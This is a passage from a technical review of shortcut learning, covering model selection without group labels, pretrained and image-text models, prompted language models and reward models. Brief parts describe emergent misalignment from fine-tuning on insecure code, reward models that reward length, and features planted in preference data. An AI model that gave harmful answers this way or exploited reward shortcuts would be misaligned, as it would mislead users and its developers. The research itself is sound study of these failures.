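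The later comparison may understate JTT's benefit because it gave both methods 50 runs, although JTT had many more combinations of settings to try. On the image datasets, ERM had three learning rates, five weight decays and seven batch sizes, or 105 combinations. JTT also had six values for the number of copies and three for the length of the first stage, or 1,890 combinations. Fifty runs cover nearly half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. Still, someone with only enough computing power for 50 runs faces the same limit, and with that many runs JTT clearly helped only on CivilComments.

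Sagawa and colleagues had tried to keep group DRO from benefiting too much from its additional settings, so they tested its extra constant at only one strength of weight decay. Group DRO still had eight combinations of settings on each image dataset, compared with three for ERM.

### Labelling part of the validation set

Labelling a small validation set is the best-supported way to avoid tuning on the wrong score. JTT needed only 119 labelled images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA to keep its full accuracy. Choosing among stronger candidates needs more examples of the smallest group, and random labelling finds them slowly. Finding 133 blond men in CelebA this way would require labelling about 15,600 people by sex. Since the hair colours are already known, labelling only blond people would find the same number of men with about 2,300 labels. The other groups are common enough that a few hundred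 more labels would cover them.

### Selection without group labels

When group labels are unavailable, one option is to select models by worst-class accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does this, and compares it with selection by average and worst-group accuracy. Worst-class accuracy gives minority examples more influence than average accuracy does if they belong to a rare class. Blond men, for example, count more than six times as much in the accuracy of CelebA's blond class as in the overall average.

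Even then, the score depends mostly on blond women. Puli and colleagues reported results for a related score, average accuracy with both classes weighted equally. Choosing ERM models by this score instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by about 15 points on CelebA, by under two on Waterbirds and not at all on CivilComments.

Another option is to infer the validation groups. XRM infers them from mistakes on held-out examples, and group DRO did about as well with these groups as with human labels. This is the strongest evidence that selection can work without group labels, but the approach needs enough mistakes to learn from. In Delzer and Bender's much smaller datasets, clustering heatmaps sometimes gave very poor labels. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there.

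CFKD, which alters images until the network's prediction changes, has its own selection score. A teacher checks each altered image, and the score is the share of images whose true label changed along with the prediction. If a network relies on a watermark, its prediction will change when only the watermark changes, which lowers the score. CFKD had the best mean group accuracy on six of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets, but it did not improve the network on asymmetric Camelyon17. It also requires someone who can judge the altered images.

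### Less noisy scores

Mussard and colleagues propose choosing models by their mean accuracy on the few worst groups. If a model is 80% accurate on each of two groups of 133 examples, the standard error of the mean is 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for one group. Averaging suits Waterbirds, where ERM does about equally badly on the two minority groups. On CelebA, ERM was already 89.1% accurate on its second-worst group in the JTT study, blond women, so half of a two-group score would come from a group that needs little help. The approach is more promising for datasets with dozens of small, similar groups.

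In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) recommend tuning by the score one wants to improve, such as worst-group loss, when there is enough validation data, and by total loss when there isn't. They studied algorithms that improve a model group by group, using a simulated task with one input and overlapping groups. They designed the task so that the settings with the lowest total loss were not those with the lowest worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by either loss improved that loss. With 260, choosing by worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one algorithm it led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss did.

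This advice is risky when the data contain a strong shortcut. The simulations used no deep networks, and the conflict between the two scores came from a few overlapping groups. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, choosing models by average accuracy lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by at least ten points. Choosing by a noisy score sometimes leads to the wrong model, but choosing by the average can lead to a model that relies on the shortcut every time. The mean of the group accuracies is a reasonable compromise, because it is less noisy than the minimum and gives minority groups as much weight as the others. Even this score was unreliable with two examples per minority group.

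### Methods with fewer settings

When fewer settings are tried, the one chosen is less likely to have done well by luck. Delzer and Bender tuned little more than weight decay for group DRO, trying five values, and used fixed settings for DFR. They think this protected both methods from lucky choices and helped group DRO in particular give more consistent results. RR-ClArC often did better with good settings, but small changes to them could cause large changes in accuracy.

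However, the number of settings alone is not a reliable guide. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group subsampling and class subsampling both had four settings, but when the team chose by average accuracy, group subsampling lost the least of any method and class subsampling lost the most. Group subsampling depends much less than the other methods on weight decay and early stopping, so a poor choice of either does less harm. It is also quick to tune, because a typical epoch takes five minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT.

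### A tuning procedure

When the spurious attribute is known, the evidence supports roughly the following procedure.

1. Label groups in the validation set before labelling the training set. Concentrate on the class that contains the smallest group, and aim for at least a hundred examples of that group.
2. Start with a method that tolerates poor settings. Use group subsampling if the training examples have group labels, or DFR if only held-out examples do. Keep the examples for refitting separate from those for validation.
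3. Tune ERM with the same selection score and at least as many runs, and use the result as the baseline.
4. Search the learning rate first, and try weight decay over several orders of magnitude. Check the validation score after every epoch.
5. Rule out settings whose worst-group accuracy is clearly low. Treat the rest as tied if their scores differ by no more than sampling error, and choose among them by the mean over groups.
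6. Repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds, and report the accuracy of every group on a test set that played no part in the choice.

The fifth step is based on calculations about noise in the scores, and no experiment described here tests it directly. The target of a hundred examples is enough to avoid large mistakes, but often too small to distinguish settings that differ by less than five points.

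None of this works as intended if the spurious attribute is unknown. Before a radiologist noticed the chest drains, nobody could have chosen a pneumothorax detector by its accuracy on patients without a drain. Inferring the groups may not help, because an algorithm can find an attribute other than the one that matters. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, clustering separated some tissue images by a black bar across the picture instead of by hospital, and often grouped CelebA faces by background colour instead of sex. Selecting a model using such groups could protect it against the wrong shortcut.

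Validation data from another source can expose some unknown shortcuts without any group labels. When Zech and colleagues strengthened the link between hospital and pneumonia, their network's AUC rose on new images from the same hospitals but fell on images from Indiana. Choosing the model by its Indiana score would have favoured the network that relied less on the hospital. This method misses shortcuts that also work at the new source. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a detector that relied on the drain could still score well there.

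## Shortcuts in pretrained vision and language models

Most of the networks in the experiments so far started from pretrained weights and still failed on minority groups. Their pretraining was small by current standards. A typical ResNet-50 is pretrained on about a million photographs, compared with billions of captioned images for the largest image-text models. Experiments up to November 2026 suggest that more pretraining gives a model better core features but does not reliably stop it from using shortcuts.

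### What pretraining changes

A better core feature reduces the need to memorise. In the earlier example with a noisy core feature, the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 50 of 1,000 training examples and the core feature in about 159. If pretraining halved the noise, the core feature would be wrong in only about 23, so by the same rough count a model that relied on it would have fewer examples to memorise than one that relied on the shortcut.

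Fine-tuning still minimises the average loss on the new dataset, however. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analyse what remains of the starting weights in logistic regression. They assume that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$, and that the loss has a minimum, which rules out perfectly separable classes. Gradient descent from the weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

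$$\hat{w} = w^*_W + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The starting weights affect the trained model only in directions in which the training inputs never vary. If all the training photographs were taken by day, pretraining can affect how the model handles night scenes, but not how much it relies on a bird or its background, because both vary in the training data. The theorem takes the features as given, though, and a pretrained network starts with better features.

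Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photographs to test whether pretraining makes networks more robust. In one experiment the tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, and in another the tint appeared only in the test images. After adjusting for accuracy on ordinary test data, they found that fine-tuned networks handled the new tint substantially better than networks trained from scratch, but the spurious tint hardly any better. A pretrained network can still have higher worst-group accuracy than one trained from scratch, but the gain is about what would be expected from its higher ordinary accuracy.

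On CelebA, fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on the full dataset gave little extra robustness. Fine-tuning it on 64 images helped much more. Half were photographs of women, and half were copies edited to switch the hair between blond and another colour. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs needed far more of them to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining let the model generalise from women to men, while the edited pairs removed the correlation between hair colour and everything else.

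### Model size and long fine-tuning

In the 2020 experiments on overparameterisation, larger networks did worse on minority groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also happens with pretrained models. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, in six sizes from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT in five sizes from 4.4 to 109 million on the text datasets. They trained without early stopping, and on CelebA for about three times as long as usual. They balanced the classes but used no group labels in training.

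Average accuracy always rose with model size. Worst-group accuracy generally rose too when classes were balanced in a suitable way. The gains were up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, most severely on CivilComments.

The suitable kind of class balancing depends on where the small groups are. On CelebA and CivilComments, weighting the rare class more and sampling it more often each caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training, to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the small group within the rare class. In CelebA, that group is blond men, and balancing makes each of them count 5.7 times as much as a person who is not blond.

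Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where the larger class contains one of the small groups. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. On Waterbirds, it worked best to discard landbirds only until they outnumbered waterbirds two to one, which keeps about 111 of the 184, and then sample both classes equally often.

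| Dataset | Best class balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | discard to 2:1, then sample equally | 81.1% |
| CelebA | discard to 1:1 | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | discard to 3:1, then sample equally | 77.6% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets. The only options were ways of balancing, so the result is weak evidence about tuning other settings.

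These results narrow the 2020 finding more than they contradict it. LaBonte and colleagues describe the older networks as trained without class balancing, but larger size did harm in runs that gave every group equal weight. Weighting examples also failed in the later study's long runs, and subsampling had already reversed the effect of size in 2020. The newer study adds that pretrained models can benefit from size even without group balancing.

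Comparing models of different sizes cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of feature quality, because a larger pretrained model usually has both more capacity and better features. The benefit of size also depends on the type of network. With ResNets, balancing the classes made size more helpful on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it raised accuracy at every size without making size more helpful.

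### Correcting a few directions

Long fine-tuning gives a network many ways to fit a few exceptions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, a method that instead freezes the trained network and allows only a small correction to its output.

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and hold out the rest.
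2. Give each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave the correct label.
3. Compute the weighted covariance of the features $e(x)$, and keep the $k$ directions with the most variance as the columns of a matrix $V_k$.
4. Add the correction $A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$ to the network's outputs, and train only $A$, using the same weights.

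The example weights are those of automatic feature reweighting without its class factor, since $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$ and $e^{-\gamma p}$ differ only by a constant factor. The new element is the limit on the number of directions, which leaves $A$ with only $2k$ parameters, compared with 4,096 for a two-class last layer on a ResNet-50, excluding intercepts. On five of the seven datasets tested, fewer than 0.5% of the directions (about ten for a ResNet-50) accounted for over 95% of the weighted variance.

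The table shows worst-group accuracy for methods that use no group labels for training or model selection. GRACE contains records of heart patients, and MIMIC-IV contains records from intensive care. Groups are defined by age and sex or by race and gender. The middle column shows the best result among the other methods that Gourabathina and colleagues list under the same conditions.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other method | MARLA |
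|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

MARLA's gains over ERM are mostly large, but its leads over the best other method are mostly under two points, and each result comes from three runs. On CheXpert, it also lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. The comparison with retraining the full last layer is better evidence for the design. Full retraining did worse than the restricted correction on all five datasets, reaching 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert.

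Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the case where the user knows only some of the groups. Protecting the known groups can hurt the others. ERM minimizes average loss, so with two groups, any model with a lower loss than ERM on the known group must have a higher loss on the other. They tuned each method on one attribute, such as race, and scored it on groups that also involved other attributes. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine such settings. It still relies on low probabilities to identify the right examples, and it cannot add a core feature that the network never learned.

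### Image-text models

An image-text model such as CLIP can classify photographs without any training on the task. One of its networks turns images into vectors, and the other does the same for captions. The user writes captions for each class, such as "a photo of a jeep car", and the model picks the class whose captions best match the image. Because there is no fine-tuning set, any shortcut must come from pretraining.

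*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* tests 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on the four groups of CelebA and the eight groups of UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars group is a combination of car type, background and nearby object. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
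|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better on the worst UrbanCars group. When the study compared models that differ only in size, it found that the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on that group on average. This average comes from 26 overlapping pairs in only 11 sets of models. If we compare only the smallest and largest model in each set, the largest did better in four sets, tied in one and did worse in six. Five of those six sets were from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, so size does not seem to be harmful in general.

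The worst-group scores went as low as 26.8% on a choice between two answers. A model that could not recognise cars would score about 50% by guessing, although one that favoured the same answer for every photograph could also score this low. Splitting the images by context is more informative. Accuracy correlated with model size at 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. If larger models had only become better at recognising cars, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image, so they apparently also became better at using the context.

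Newer models were not consistently better either. SigLIP 2 models averaged 60.1% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 67.9% for the older SigLIP. The amount of training data predicted performance better than model size did. The study also attributes gains of up to 25 points to careful data filtering, but the models it compared also differ in design. For another pair of similarly sized datasets, one filtered and one unfiltered, the average was 62.0% in both cases.

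Multimodal chat models, which answer written questions about images, also make these mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 types of spurious correlation from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models scored 37.1%, and fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%. The improvement suggests that the questions were not simply beyond the models' ability. The initial scores are low partly because the collection started from one model's errors, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

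### A marker planted in film reviews

Comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning can distinguish a shortcut from a lack of ability. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in a training set and fine-tuned small language models to classify the reviews. In the test set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones carried the marker, making four equal groups. The figures are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters.

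| Model | Test accuracy | Gap between majority and minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88% | about 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 51% | 83 points |
| Fine-tuned, with most of the change removed | 87% | 4 points |

These averages imply that the fine-tuned model was right on over 90% of reviews where the marker pointed to the correct label and on only about 10% where it pointed to the wrong one. The model could already classify most reviews before fine-tuning. The reviews still expressed opinions that it could learn from during fine-tuning, although Sun and Troitskii call the marker the only learnable signal. Gradient starvation is a more likely explanation, since the marker alone can bring the loss close to zero.

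The last row comes from a remedy applied after training. For each weight matrix, the change made by fine-tuning is a sum of simple components,

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

ordered by size. The method keeps the largest components and discards the rest. On the marked reviews, keeping 5% of them mostly undid the fine-tuning.

On four datasets with natural shortcuts, including CivilComments and MultiNLI, the method reduced the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This held for all three models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. But the researchers chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap, which requires group labels.

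Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with less compute, limits the rank during training. It did not reduce the gap as much as MARLA did at the same accuracy, so limiting the rank is not enough on its own. MARLA also gives more weight to likely errors and uses them to choose its directions.

A shortcut learned in fine-tuning can affect more than one label. Fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this to the model learning a general trait that happens to correlate with the training examples. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, its method removed all the misaligned answers measured and kept 98% of task performance.

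### Language models answering prompts

A prompted model has no fine-tuning set to blame, but test questions can still contain cues that it learned to use elsewhere. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from language inference questions and measured how much of each model's performance remained. With accuracy $s$ and chance accuracy $c$, the share retained is

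$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}.$$

A model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on questions with three possible answers would retain about 65% of its accuracy above chance. The systems that answered directly all retained 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset of questions written to defeat shortcut cues. Model size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 retained 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

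The models might have seen MultiNLI during pretraining and recognised the damaged questions. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from texts published after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight language models retained more of their performance on new items in MultiNLI's style than on items written without its best-known cues. When the researchers instead removed function words, which include many of the cues, the advantage reversed. The models could therefore use the cues on questions they had never seen, but the test does not show how much they rely on those cues when the nouns are present.

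Removing words also made some models give nearly the same answer to every question, which can look like a lack of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained only 22% on MultiNLI without nouns by raw accuracy, but 49% after correction for its preferred answer. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception to the main pattern, with 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may reduce the use of such cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 questions per task.

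In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The short distance is the shortcut, and it misleads whenever an unstated condition overrides it.

To test whether the need to have the car at a car wash affected models' answers, the researchers varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop, using seven models whose output probabilities they could read. At the same distance, every model gave driving a higher probability for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the requirement did affect their answers. At 100 metres, six of the seven still gave walking a higher probability than driving to the car wash, because the short distance outweighed this effect.

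A model can also correctly answer "drive" without considering the condition if it always recommends the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the condition, so the cautious choice is right in only one version. Selectivity is the difference in how often a model makes that choice between the two versions.

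| | Cautious choice, condition present | Cautious choice, condition absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth among the ten models tested when both versions of each question were scored, but it would have come first if only the versions with the condition present had counted. Newer models often did better, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters, but GPT-5.4 came ninth. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

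### Reward models and preference data

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the usual loss is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss, with the difference in scores as the margin, so a reward model can learn shortcuts just as a classifier does. For length, the majority group is the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and the minority group is those in which they preferred the shorter one. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ higher. Its accuracy would then be 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority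 group.

One way to test whether a reward model relies on length is to lengthen an answer without improving it. If the score rises, the model is rewarding length itself. This test is more direct than measuring accuracy on the minority pairs, since accuracy could be low there just because those pairs are harder to judge.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which training on preferences taught models little more than to write longer answers. For their own experiment, the researchers planted other surface features in the training data. In one task, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date and the rejected ones did not. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training data.

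One study trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using three methods: imitation of the preferred answers, DPO, and KTO. DPO and KTO learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The study then measured accuracy on a wider range of questions.

Raising the planted share from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy. Among the tasks of answering questions about a document, accuracy fell most when every preferred answer in the planted data was "no answer". On the other document tasks, imitation scored about 40% to 48% and the preference methods about 30% to 34%, but the preference methods did better on arithmetic problems. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

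The experiment shows that surface patterns in preference data can make a chatbot's answers worse, but overall accuracy cannot distinguish reliance on a planted feature from a general loss of ability. Telling the two apart would require comparing the same trained model's performance on pairs where the feature favours the better answer and pairs where it favours the worse one.
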